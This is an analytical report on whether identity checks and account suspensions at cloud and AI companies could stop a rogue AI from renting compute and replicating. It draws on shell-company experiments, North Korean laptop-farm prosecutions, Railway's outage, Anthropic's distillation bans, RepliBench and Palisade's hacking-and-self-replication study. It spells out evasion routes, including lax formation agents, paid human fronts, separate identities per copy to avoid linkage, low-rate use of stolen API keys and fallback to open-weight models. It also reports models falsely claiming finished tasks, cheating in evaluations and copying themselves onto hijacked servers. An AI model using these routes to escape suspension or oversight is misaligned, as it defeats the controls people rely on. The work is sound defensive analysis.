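Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are meant to establish who is opening an account, which investigators need to know if they later trace a payment to it. Real checks are much weaker than a perfect check, which would keep a rogue AI from opening an account at all, since it isn't a person and has no passport. The best evidence of how well they work comes from a field experiment with fictitious customers and from American court cases about North Koreans who took remote jobs under false names.

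### Who checks what

A full KYC check has five steps. The provider collects the customer's details, verifies them against documents or registers, and screens the customer against sanctions lists. Once the account is open, the provider monitors its use and reports suspicious activity to the government. If the customer is a company, the provider also has to identify its beneficial owners, the people who really control it.

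Of these services, banks check their customers most thoroughly. American law requires them to identify customers and beneficial owners, assess their risk, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity (Egan and Heim, 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*). Payment firms usually do much the same. Cloud companies typically look for fraud and check that the customer can pay. In 2023, American cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI processors. They are well placed to monitor customers, though, because they bill by the hour and so know how much computing each one uses.

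The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, says company-formation agents should also collect and verify identity documents. Public company registers have often verified nothing. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) mentions a British entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Britain did not require directors and owners to verify their identities until November 2025.

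Formation agents matter because a company can hold a bank account and sign a contract in its own name. In a footnote about AI systems that seek computing power to replicate themselves, Egan and Heim suggest making sure that whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity. But a shell company, which has no real business, is also a legal entity, so an AI that could buy one would satisfy that test.

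### Buying a company without a passport

Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how easily a stranger can buy a shell company whose owner can't be traced. In 2010 and 2011 they posed as 21 fictitious consultants and asked formation agents what a company would cost and which identity documents they would need. In *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, they report sending 7,456 emails to 3,771 agents in 180 countries.

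Among the agents who replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification. This includes 22% who asked for no documents at all and about 26% who would accept an uncertified copy. The 22% figure applies to a customer with no papers, and the 48% figure to one who can produce a plausible scan of a passport.

Most emails went unanswered. If silence and refusal both count as successful screening, a customer had to approach about 11 agents on average to find one who would ask for no identification. Software that can write thousands of emails could easily do this. At the first round's rate of 8.7% per agent, 50 emails would have about a 99% chance of producing at least one such offer, assuming the agents' responses were independent.

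The researchers also varied the customer's story at random to see whether agents were more careful with suspicious people.

| What the email suggested | Agents outside the US: no documents required | Agents outside the US: no reply | US agents: no documents required | US agents: no reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer from a rich country with little corruption | 8.7% | 44.9% | 11.1% | 72.6% |
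| Government procurement in a corrupt country | 8.9% | 53.6% | 10.1% | 78.2% |
| Links to terrorism | 5.4% | 58.1% | 5.7% | 82.2% |
| Customer mentions the FATF rule | 9.0% | 48.6% | 9.8% | 76.0% |
| Customer mentions the US tax authority | Not tested | Not tested | 7.6% | 79.9% |
| Customer offers extra money for secrecy | 6.0% | 49.9% | Not tested | Not tested |

Agents were less likely to answer the customer with apparent links to terrorism. Among agents outside the United States who did answer him, 13% asked for no documents, only slightly below the 16% among those who answered the low-risk customer. Agents treated the apparently corrupt official almost the same as other customers. A rogue AI would have no reason to resemble either man and could pose as an ordinary consultant from a low-risk country.

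Identity checks were weakest in rich countries. Findley and colleagues report that a customer needed about 10 approaches to be offered an anonymous shell company in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD, about 12 in developing countries, and more than 25 in offshore financial centres. American agents seldom replied to foreigners, but more than 40% of those who did reply offered a company with no identification. Using data from 1,639 firms, Allred, Findley and colleagues also found in *Anonymous shell companies* that agents in OECD countries were less compliant than those in developing ones.

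A second round in 2020 and 2021 found no improvement after a decade of new rules. The share of approaches that led to an offer without documents rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share in which agents demanded certified identification fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds used different pools of agents, so the apparent decline in compliance may not be real.

These figures describe offers, and some agents might have asked for a passport before completing the sale. An AI that bought such a company would also need a bank account for it to use ordinary money. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, sent requests for corporate accounts to all the world's internationally connected banks. The banks hardly distinguished between risky and innocuous companies, and larger sums didn't make them more interested. The researchers think banks may simply follow routines. Routine checks can still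 stop an applicant who lacks a required document, but they give little protection against one who has every document and an implausible story.

### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea has for years tried to get past identity checks on a much larger scale. It has "thousands of state-controlled IT workers" who try to get jobs at companies in the United States and allied countries, according to an FBI official interviewed in Volz's *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream*. The workers use stolen or invented identities. Americans receive the laptops that employers send and keep them running at home, so that the workers seem to live there. Investigators call these setups laptop farms.

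Court cases show how often employers accepted these people. The largest case in the table below comes from the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, and the Prince and Knoot cases come from its *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*.

| Case | Employers deceived | Earnings | Period | Payment to American helpers |
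|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang (sentences in April 2026) | More than 100 | More than $5 million | 2021–2024 | Nearly $700,000 among six people |
| Erick Prince (sentence in May 2026) | More than 64 | More than $943,000 | 2020–2024 | $89,000 to Prince |
| Matthew Knoot (sentence in May 2026) | At least 4 | More than $250,000 | 2022–2023 | $15,100 to Knoot |
| Ohio indictment (October 2026) | More than 70 | More than $3 million | 2019–2025 | No figure |

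The Ohio figures are still allegations, and the totals in the Prince case cover several other defendants. Some of the employers were Fortune 500 companies, which can afford good background checks. The Wangs' network used the identities of at least 80 real Americans. According to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*, Oleksandr Didenko sold stolen identities to workers who got jobs at 40 American companies, and he received a five-year sentence.

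An AI could pay for its own servers with earnings of this size. The two rented servers in the previous section's example would cost about $276,000 a year. The Wangs' network earned roughly $1.3 million a year, enough to run four or five copies of the AI, each on two such servers, before other expenses. The AI would still have to do the work well enough to keep the jobs, as the North Koreans evidently did.

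Enforcement has grown, but the scheme apparently has too. On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced two arrests and the seizure of about 187 devices, and an FBI official said 14 people had been charged. The Korea Times' *US clamps down on N. Korean IT worker schemes* (2026) reports that in late September agents went to more than 40 homes in Texas that they knew or suspected to be laptop farms. Yet the security company CrowdStrike told Volz that it had found an average of two new laptop-farm cases a day in September and thought there were many more.

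We can't calculate the failure rate of identity checks from these cases, because nobody has counted the North Koreans whom employers turned away. Employers also have more chances to notice something wrong than a cloud company does, because they interview applicants and see their work every day, while a cloud company may never speak to its customer. On the other hand, the North Koreans were people and could answer questions on a video call, whereas an AI would have to fake a human being.

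### Proposals for checks on cloud customers

Egan and Heim propose that the US government require companies that provide computing for AI to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks. A provider would identify each customer and its beneficial owners, ask what the computing was for, keep records, and report any customer that matched a high-risk profile, with unclear funding as one warning sign.

The full check would apply only above a threshold, which Egan and Heim would initially set at the amount of computing used to train a model like GPT-4. The provider would track each customer's total computing use, issue warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, and end access if the customer reached it without passing the check. Egan and Heim think few customers would fall near the threshold, because developers of the largest models use vastly more computing than almost anyone else.

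This threshold is sensible for finding companies that train very large models, but it would miss a rogue AI that rents servers only to run itself. Egan and Heim estimate that training GPT-4 cost about $50 million. An AI with a server bill of $23,000 a month would take about 180 years to spend that much. Cheaper processors would shorten that time, but not enough to matter. A thousand copies would together spend $50 million in a little over two months, but the provider would notice only if it knew that all thousand accounts belonged to the same customer.

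Egan and Heim acknowledge that their proposal covers the development of AI but not inference, the use of a model that has already been trained. A later plan, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), has the same focus. It includes KYC for buyers of computing among the tools for a global "pause button" that would stop large training runs.

Providers could also look at what a customer's machines are doing. According to Heim and colleagues, providers can probably use information they already hold to work out how much computing a job has used and whether it is large-scale training or inference. They can't confirm finer details, such as which data a customer trained on, without access to the customer's code and data. A rogue AI running on a rented server would look like inference, as would a chatbot company's servers. Workload checks might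 be more useful against an AI that began to train a successor.

American rules have moved slowly towards a broader check. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify and record the identity of people who apply for accounts, to counter cyberattacks. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 added a requirement to report foreign customers who train highly capable models. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out both orders. It would have required cloud companies and their foreign resellers to run identification programmes for foreign customers, regardless of how many servers they rented.

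The department had not finalized the proposed rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Trump's own 2021 order remained in effect. Even the proposed rule might have done little against an AI with a stolen American identity, because the rule's main checks applied to foreigners. North Korea's workers avoided suspicion partly by posing as Americans.

Egan and Heim suggest combining the two approaches, with a light check for every cloud customer and a thorough one above the training threshold. At first, the light check would matter most against a rogue AI. It would have to cover small rentals and domestic customers, and would be easier to pass than the thorough one.

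### The human who passes the check for the AI

Better detection of forged documents would not stop a human helper who lends an AI an account, because the helper's documents are real.

The definition of a beneficial owner makes the problem worse. Under American rules, a beneficial owner is an individual who owns at least 25% of a company or exercises substantial control over it. If a woman owns all of a small company and does whatever an AI tells her, she would correctly name herself as the owner, and the form has no place to name the AI.

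The North Koreans have paid their helpers little. Based on the figures in the table, helpers received about 14% of the earnings in the Wang case, 9% in the Prince case and 6% in the Knoot case. The last two percentages may be too low, since other people may also have taken a share. Fortune (2025) reports that Christina Chapman charged $176,850 for her help in an earlier case. All these helpers risked prison, and the Wangs were sentenced to nine years and nearly eight.

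Some helpers don't know what they are helping with. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman describe Lu Zhang, a woman in New Zealand who was convicted on 74 counts of giving a false address. The court quickly released her once it was clear that she knew of no other crimes. The group behind the companies in her case had also formed shell companies that laundered money for a Mexican drug cartel. An AI could likewise hire someone to do what looked like routine paperwork.

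The need for a human helper is still a constraint. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) warns that the workers increasingly pay Americans to appear on camera, attend meetings and even give fingerprints, to counter police action and better detection by companies. Better checks therefore seem to have made it harder to rely on false papers alone. The scheme continues, but the checks have made it depend on more people, who must be paid and can confess.

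Police can also stop a helper faster than the network behind them. Knoot's part in his scheme ended the day the FBI searched his home in August 2023. The eight other people indicted with the Wangs were still at large in April 2026. If police found an AI's helper, they might be able to stop everything running through that person's accounts that same day, but the AI could continue elsewhere with another helper.

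### Privacy, cost and countries that do not check

Anyone arguing for checks on every cloud customer has to consider the people the checks would harm. Maryland Today describes a woman whose bank closed her account after a suspicious $10,000 deposit and called her a criminal. She fought the bank for a year before a lawyer established that someone had stolen her identity. More aggressive checks could do the same to many people, including the Americans whose names North Korea's workers used. If an AI stole a customer's identity, the provider might suspend the real customer too.

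Egan and Heim try to limit the loss of privacy by having providers rely on what they already know, such as processor hours and the type of server a customer rents, without looking at code or data. But the check would put home addresses and government identity numbers into the records of many more companies, where thieves could steal them and use them to pass other companies' checks.

Financial companies spent an estimated $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in the United States in 2022, according to figures cited by Egan and Heim. Small firms spend more relative to their size. *The Weight of Compliance* (Agca, Slutzky and Zeume, 2026) cites a survey in which anti-money-laundering work cost small banks an average of 0.83% of assets and large banks 0.08%. The paper also found that in places more exposed to money laundering, small banks shrank and large ones grew when enforcement became stricter.

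If cloud companies reacted in the same way, the market would have fewer suppliers. That would hurt competition but help defenders, because an AI would have fewer substitutes. Egan and Heim expect low costs under their plan because few customers would reach the threshold. Costs would be higher if every small rental required a check.

Customers who dislike the checks can go abroad. Egan and Heim want an international body for computing modelled on the FATF, which has persuaded nearly every country to pass laws against money laundering. The shell-company experiment gives reason to doubt that model, because agents in the FATF's founding countries broke its rules more often than agents in the offshore centres those countries criticised. Countries with stricter laws did tend to have more careful agents in the 2010 data, but the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation between countries.

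Penalties may improve compliance more than rules alone. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when reports increased sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. In the shell-company experiment, American agents were less likely to offer a company without asking for identity documents when the email mentioned the tax authority, which they probably feared more than the FATF. A government could put similar pressure on its own cloud companies, but the United States would have much less influence over a foreign host that doesn't buy American chips or need an American bank.

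### What a false customer leaves behind

Even a check that an AI can pass may slow it down. The first delay might be short, since an agent can set up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars or less. The delay could be more serious after a suspension, if the provider refuses the old identity and the AI has to find another, perhaps with a new helper and bank account.

The check also creates records. American tax records listed most of the pay in Knoot's case under the name of one man, Andrew M., whose identity the workers had stolen. At least four companies had paid for the work. It is suspicious for one person to hold several full-time jobs, but each employer saw only its own part, and the scheme ran for about a year.

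Records can also connect accounts that look separate. In June 2025, eight months after agents searched the helpers' homes in the Wang case, the authorities announced that they had seized 29 financial accounts and 17 web domains used by the same network. The accounts held tens of thousands of dollars, less than 2% of what the network had earned.

A response that took eight months would be useless against an AI that could move in hours. But a cloud company can search its own customer records without a court's permission, and once it had identified one of the AI's accounts, it could immediately close every account with the same owner, address or bank card. Identity records could therefore supply the shared trait that helped defenders so much in the replication model. The Wangs' network used about 80 identities for more than 100 employers, so it probably reused some of them. An AI could avoid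 this link by giving each copy its own identity and helper, but it would then have to pay more people, any of whom might go to the police.

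## Account suspensions at cloud and AI companies

A cloud company can close an account without knowing who controls it, and the decision is sometimes automated. On 19 May 2026 an automated sweep at Google Cloud suspended the account of Railway, which hosts programs and databases for about three million users. Google restored the account within minutes, but the disruption lasted about eight hours and spread to programs that weren't running on Google's machines.

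### How one suspension spread

Railway ran its customers' programs on Google Cloud, on AWS and on its own hardware. According to *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), the suspension of its Google Cloud account immediately stopped everything it ran there, including its databases and the dashboard its customers used. Programs on AWS and on Railway's own hardware kept running, but visitors reached them through proxies, servers that pass each request to the right machine. The proxies got their directions from a service hosted at Google and kept a temporary copy, called a cache. When the cache expired, visitors could no longer reach any program on Railway.

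| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:10 | Railway's monitoring raises an alarm |
| 22:19 | Engineers discover that Google has suspended the account |
| 22:22 | Railway files an urgent ticket and contacts its account manager at Google |
| 22:29 | Google restores access, but the servers remain stopped |
| 22:35 | The cached directions begin to expire |
| 23:54 | All the disks are ready, but the network is still down |
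| 01:38 | Visitors' traffic flows again |
| 02:47 | The code-hosting service GitHub starts limiting Railway's connections |
| 04:00 | Railway confirms that its dashboard and logins work |
| 06:14 | Railway moves from repairing the service to monitoring it |

Khanduri and De Arkland also give 22:20 as the time of the suspension, which can't be right if engineers discovered it a minute earlier. The suspension probably lasted about 20 minutes rather than nine. Either way, the programs outside Google began to disappear six minutes after Google lifted the suspension.

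Restoring the account did not restart the services that had been running in it. Disks, servers and the network each needed separate repairs, and visitors' traffic returned more than three hours after Google had restored access. Google's mistake then led a second supplier to restrict Railway. Railway's systems sent GitHub so many repeated requests that GitHub limited them, which blocked some users from logging in.

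A rogue AI with copies at three cloud companies might be vulnerable in the same way. If every copy got its passwords or instructions from one account, closing that account could disable them all. Railway had tested its network against the loss of several machines but still depended on one company in a way that could bring everything down. However, its programs on AWS kept running, and an AI that only made outgoing connections might have been unaffected by the loss of the proxies. A hidden dependency therefore helps defenders most when the AI needs it to run its model or pay its bills.

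A target that survives a suspension also has a reason to prepare for the next one. Railway is spreading its databases across AWS and its own machines, and plans to keep Google only as a backup. An AI that survived a suspension could similarly reduce its dependence on any one provider.

### What a mistaken suspension costs

Google has not publicly explained the suspension, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026). TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026) reports, without naming a source, that Google had seen a surge of abuse across many accounts, mainly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users. Railway says it received no warning. The error rate is unknown because nobody has published how many accounts were in the sweep or how many of them were innocent.

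Railway was unusually well placed to get help, since it reportedly spent more than $10 million a year with Google and had an account manager to call. One of its engineers complained that Google took nearly an hour to engage, although Railway's own timeline shows the account restored seven minutes after the urgent ticket. A small customer would probably have waited longer.

Much of the harm fell on people who had no contract with Google. Railway's users couldn't retrieve their database backups during the outage because the dashboard and the API were offline. One business customer told InfoQ that it had made an emergency move to Microsoft Azure.

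A simple calculation shows when a provider should accept this risk. Suppose that wrongly suspending a customer costs C, that leaving a rogue AI running during an investigation costs H, and that the chance that the account belongs to the AI is p. Immediate suspension is worthwhile if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently if

p > C/(C + H).

In the earlier example, a test flagged about a thousand innocent customers along with one AI, so p was about 0.1%. Suspending all of them at once would make sense only if delay would do about a thousand times as much harm as an average mistaken suspension. A dangerous AI could well do that much more harm than a day's suspension does to a small business. But Railway hosted around ten million services, so C, the harm from a mistaken suspension, can be enormous for a single account.

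A provider might therefore suspend small accounts right away but investigate large ones first. An AI that rented its server through a company like Railway would then benefit from that company's size. Google could stop the AI only by suspending Railway, which would also cut off Railway's other users, whereas Railway could close just the AI's account.

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, advise policymakers to look for the least disruptive intervention that would stop an incident and to find out who controls it. Restricting API access may be enough against a person who misuses a commercial model. They think an agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broader measures, which need more coordination and could do more collateral damage.

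A provider could also lower C with a partial suspension, such as blocking an account from starting new servers while staff investigate. This would barely affect most honest customers, and it would stop the AI from using that account to make more copies of itself, but the copy already running there would keep working.

### Accounts that come back after a ban

Companies that sell access to AI models also ban accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is one of the most detailed descriptions of this. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their own models on the outputs of its model, Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Fortune (2026) reported these as allegations. Anthropic has an interest in making the accusation, because it competes with all three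 companies and supports restrictions on selling chips to China.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Shared payment methods and synchronised traffic; technical data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Technical data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Technical data about its requests and servers; timing that matched its product plans |

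The three figures are consistent with the total and come to an average of about 690 exchanges per account. That is not much for one customer, since an agent that called a model once a minute would make about as many calls in half a day. Moonshot's average was much higher. It used only hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and says the three companies bought it from resellers who ran large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Anthropic doesn't report how long the accounts lasted or how quickly the replacements appeared, the two figures that would be most useful for the replication model. MiniMax did adapt quickly when Anthropic released a new model,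 redirecting nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Banning these accounts one at a time evidently did not end the campaigns. Anthropic had more success connecting accounts through shared features such as a payment method or the timing of requests. It has since built tools to detect coordinated groups of accounts and tightened checks on the programs resellers exploited most, which are those for students, security researchers and start-ups. It also shares technical details with other AI companies and cloud providers.

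Copies of a rogue AI might be detectable in the same way, because they would probably send a model similar instructions. But thousands of honest customers can also send similar instructions if they run the same popular agent program, so a shared payment card would be better evidence. The copying campaigns also needed an enormous number of narrow, repetitive requests, whereas an AI trying to earn money might do varied work that looked like any other customer's.

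Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could follow the operation from data collection to release. Investigators might hope to learn similar things by watching a rogue AI. Anthropic doesn't say whether it delayed any bans to gather this information.

A company can report only the misuse it has caught, so these figures don't show what share of fraudulent accounts Anthropic missed. Tests with a known number of attacks give a better idea of how much a monitor misses. In one test described by Axios, Anthropic ran 40 attacks ten times each through its automated monitor for sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The monitor caught eight of the attacks every time, 12 only some of the time, and 20 never. If an AI kept repeating its misbehaviour, the monitor would probably catch the 12 kinds of attack sooner or later, but perhaps never the 20. The attacks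 were simulated and Anthropic designed them to be difficult, so the monitor might catch ordinary misbehaviour much more often.

### When the account belongs to someone else

Programs usually connect to an AI company's service with an API key, a secret string of characters that belongs to an account. Anyone who has the key can use the account. If a thief uses it, the company's records show the name of the victim, who may have passed every identity check. The company can revoke the key without closing the victim's account, so a mistake does less harm, but this doesn't reveal who the thief was.

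Some thieves are easy to notice because they make so many calls. The criminals who used one victim's access to make more than 500,000 model calls made several hundred times as many as the average account in the copying campaigns. An AI that made a few calls an hour with a stolen key would be much harder to distinguish from the victim's own traffic.

Resale further weakens the link between accounts and users. A reseller may route many people's requests through one account, or spread one person's requests across many accounts. A ban can therefore cut off unrelated users while leaving the intended target with nearly all its access. This makes the number of accounts a company has banned a poor measure of how many users it has stopped.

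### Open-weight models as a substitute

An agent that loses access to a closed model can switch to an open-weight one if it can find somewhere to run the new model. Many companies rent access to the same open-weight models, so no single developer can withdraw them. In the probability model, this switch moves the agent from a layer with one supplier to a layer with many. The agent could also download the model and run it on rented servers, but it would then have to pay for the servers and depend on a cloud company.

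The agent would probably lose some ability, because the best open-weight models have generally trailed the best closed ones. How much it loses depends on the size of the gap and the speed of progress. Suppose, for illustration, that the length of task the best models can complete doubles every four months. An open-weight model three months behind could manage tasks about 60% as long as the best closed model could. At six months behind, the figure would be about 35%, and at a year, about 12%.

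The loss would matter most if the agent had to outwit the companies looking for it, since they would still have the better models. If the agent only needed to earn enough to cover its own costs, suspension would at worst delay it until an open-weight model became as capable as the one it had lost.

The copying campaigns could shorten the gap. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have all released open-weight models, so abilities copied through fraudulent accounts could end up in models that nobody can suspend. Anthropic claims that these companies' rapid progress depends in significant part on such copying. It counted 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, which is a lot of training material, but only 150,000 by DeepSeek, which seem too few to explain much of its progress, even if it chose them well.

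### Should suspension be the last layer?

Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, argued in an essay of 23 November 2026 that companies should not rely on a kill switch. Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’* quotes his comparison with a car, whose emergency brake is "there as a last resort" behind the ordinary brakes and steering. Garman wants engineers to control what a system can do regardless of what is running inside it. He argues that an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer. TechRadar's *'Get the foundation right'* (2026) reports that he also compares AI models to water, which gets into a basement through any crack in the foundation without intending to.

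AWS sells the engineering that Garman recommends. About a week after the essay, he introduced products for controlling agents, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (2026). His argument still makes sense for agents that companies deploy themselves. An agent that can't open a cloud account or spend money has a much harder time escaping, and limits on its permissions work even if nobody is watching.

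But these limits offer little help against an AI that already has its own account. The AI is then the customer and has all of a customer's permissions, not a smaller set inherited from a human operator. AWS could limit how much it rents, but would have to suspend the account to stop it. Garman's comparison allows for suspension, since he would keep the emergency brake. The disagreement is over how much effort should go into making suspension fast.

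OpenAI's staff took two and a half hours to stop their runaway research run, which is a good reason to want faster shutdowns. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, and NDTV quotes its admission that the run's failure to do so led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". A faster switch would have saved little of that time unless staff had also agreed beforehand on when to use it.

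OpenAI's Control Room now gives every research job an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks whether the job is still allowed before producing output, so stopping a job doesn't depend on its cooperation. A stopped job can continue for up to 35 seconds because permissions are cached, just as Railway's programs stayed reachable through old routes. OpenAI also designed the system to stop model output if Control Room fails. This is safer against a rogue AI, but a fault in Control Room could halt legitimate research across the company. A cloud provider that copied the design would be risking its customers' businesses.

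The alternatives to suspension by a provider are slower. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that American officials could not lawfully cut an escaped AI's electricity quickly, and that if companies refused to act, the realistic route would be through the courts. Even a court order to cut the power might not stop the machines at once, since backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost grid power.

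Better engineering could also make fast suspension less disruptive. One of the new AWS products gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity, and Salesforce's MuleSoft has developed an "Agent Kill Switch" that targets the resources agents need. If a company can tell its agents apart, it can cut off one without stopping the rest. An AI that rented a server under an invented name would have no reason to register with either system, so the server's provider would still have to either suspend the whole account or leave it open.

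## Tests of whether AI systems can obtain accounts, money and compute

To run a copy of itself on a server rented under an invented name, an AI would have to open an account, pay for the server and get the copy working there. Researchers have tested these abilities since 2023, mostly with imitation services. They know much more about how often an AI can get a service than about how long it could keep one, and very little about how quickly it could replace one that a provider had taken away.

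The tests began at ARC Evals, which later became METR. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues gave four agents 12 tasks, and the agents completed only the easiest ones. The researchers supplied the accounts for most of the tasks because agents often failed to create their own.

### RepliBench

The most complete published design is RepliBench, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) released in April 2025. AISI worked backwards from an AI copying itself across the internet to the abilities this would require, and grouped them into four domains: obtaining weights, obtaining money or compute, replicating, and keeping access over time. The benchmark has 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families. In one family, an agent has to copy itself across a network of machines, and the researchers then check whether the copy can do the same.

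AISI ran the tests in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, for safety. Where it could, it replaced outside services such as cloud providers and payment processors with simulated ones. For example, it simulated the email and text-message checks for opening an AWS account, and the people whom models tried to persuade to give them money. Otherwise the models would have been submitting false documents to real companies. But the simulated sign-up pages presumably left out the reviews that a company's fraud team can carry out after an account is opened.

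The main results are pass@10 scores, which give the chance that at least one of ten attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, pass@10 is 1 − (1 − p)^10. A model that succeeds in 6.7% of attempts therefore has a pass@10 of 50%, and one that succeeds in 20% of attempts has a pass@10 of 89%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models in the AI Security Institute's paper, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine when given the hardest versions of the tasks. The models were good at tasks with clear interfaces. They could navigate a cloud provider's website, rent a server of a suitable size and make cryptocurrency payments. But they failed the KYC check completely and struggled to set up copies that would keep running. AISI expected later models to do much better on the KYC check. It also noted that a human helper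 could do the steps a model can't. North Korea's remote workers have found helpers cheaply.

Whether it is fair to allow ten attempts depends on whether one provider sees all the failures. A cloud company that has rejected nine applications from one customer has good reason to refuse the tenth, but ten companies that see one application each may notice nothing. Suppose that an AI has to complete four steps and that each attempt at a step has an independent 6.7% chance of success. It completes all four about 6% of the time if it gets ten attempts at each step, but only about once in 50,000 tries if it gets one. Real attempts are less independent, because a model that lacks a skill altogether will fail every time. Still, a provider that allows few retries could get good protection from a fairly weak check.

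Some RepliBench scores may be too low, because models sometimes claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, or noticed that the setting was artificial and refused to continue. Other scores may be too high. AISI reported in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, though those evaluations are separate from RepliBench.

According to AISI, a model that can't do every component task probably can't replicate by itself, but a model that can do each task separately might still fail to do them in sequence.

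### From under 5% to over 60%

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores are now out of date. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks the best models on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. In early 2023 the best model had a success rate below 5%. By summer 2025 two unnamed models had passed 60%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Claude's 15 families out of 20, because they cover fewer evaluations and measure average success rather than the number of families above a threshold.

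AISI nevertheless thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean a model could replicate, or that it would try to. AISI had seen no model spontaneously attempt to replicate.

In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did better at obtaining compute and money than at installing copies on that compute and keeping access to it. If this pattern holds with real companies, closing accounts later would target a weaker ability than checks at sign-up do. It may not hold, because the tasks about keeping access mostly tested whether a model could build a durable system, and a model could fail them through poor engineering without any provider trying to stop it.

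As of its post of 26 October 2026, AISI had announced no newer RepliBench score on its blog. Developers also have less reason now to publish their own scores. Anthropic's safety policy originally made autonomous replication a trigger for stricter safeguards, but *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that the 2026 version dropped this trigger. OpenAI moved replication from the abilities it tracks to a research category, so a high score no longer delays a release.

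Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies on it pointed in opposite directions. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability that an AI could replicate. They rated none of the 19 studies highly on whether its results would hold outside the test.

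### Copying to machines that nobody rented

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a study by the research group Palisade, reports the highest success rates published in 2026, but its AI agents didn't have to rent anything. Palisade instructed them to break into a server that the researchers had made vulnerable and install a working AI model on it. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

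| Model | Runs | Refusals | Success rate in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 59 | 11 | 33% |

GPT-5.4 succeeded in only 15% of its runs when refusals are included. The higher figure, which excludes refusals, is more relevant to a rogue AI because it would be unlikely to refuse to carry out its own plan.

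The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. Their scores therefore measure skill at installing a model, not at stealing their own weights from a developer. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself, and it is small enough to run on a single processor that cloud companies rent for $1 to $2 an hour.

Each server had one simple weakness and none of the defences a company would normally add, and the instructions told the agent which server to attack. Outside the laboratory, the agent would first have to find a vulnerable machine with suitable processors, which is the most likely bottleneck according to the study.

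An AI that could hijack servers in the wild would not need to open an account, pay a bill or pass an identity check, so it would avoid the step at which every RepliBench model failed. It would still depend on outside services. The owner of a hijacked server can switch it off, and usually a hosting company or network operator can disconnect it. As with a stolen cloud account, the owner would want to act but would first have to notice the intrusion.

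In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, then from there to Finland and then to India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. That is about 54 minutes per copy, compared with ten days in the earlier example of the replication model. But the researchers had prepared all the targets, so the 54 minutes doesn't include the time an AI would need to find a machine.

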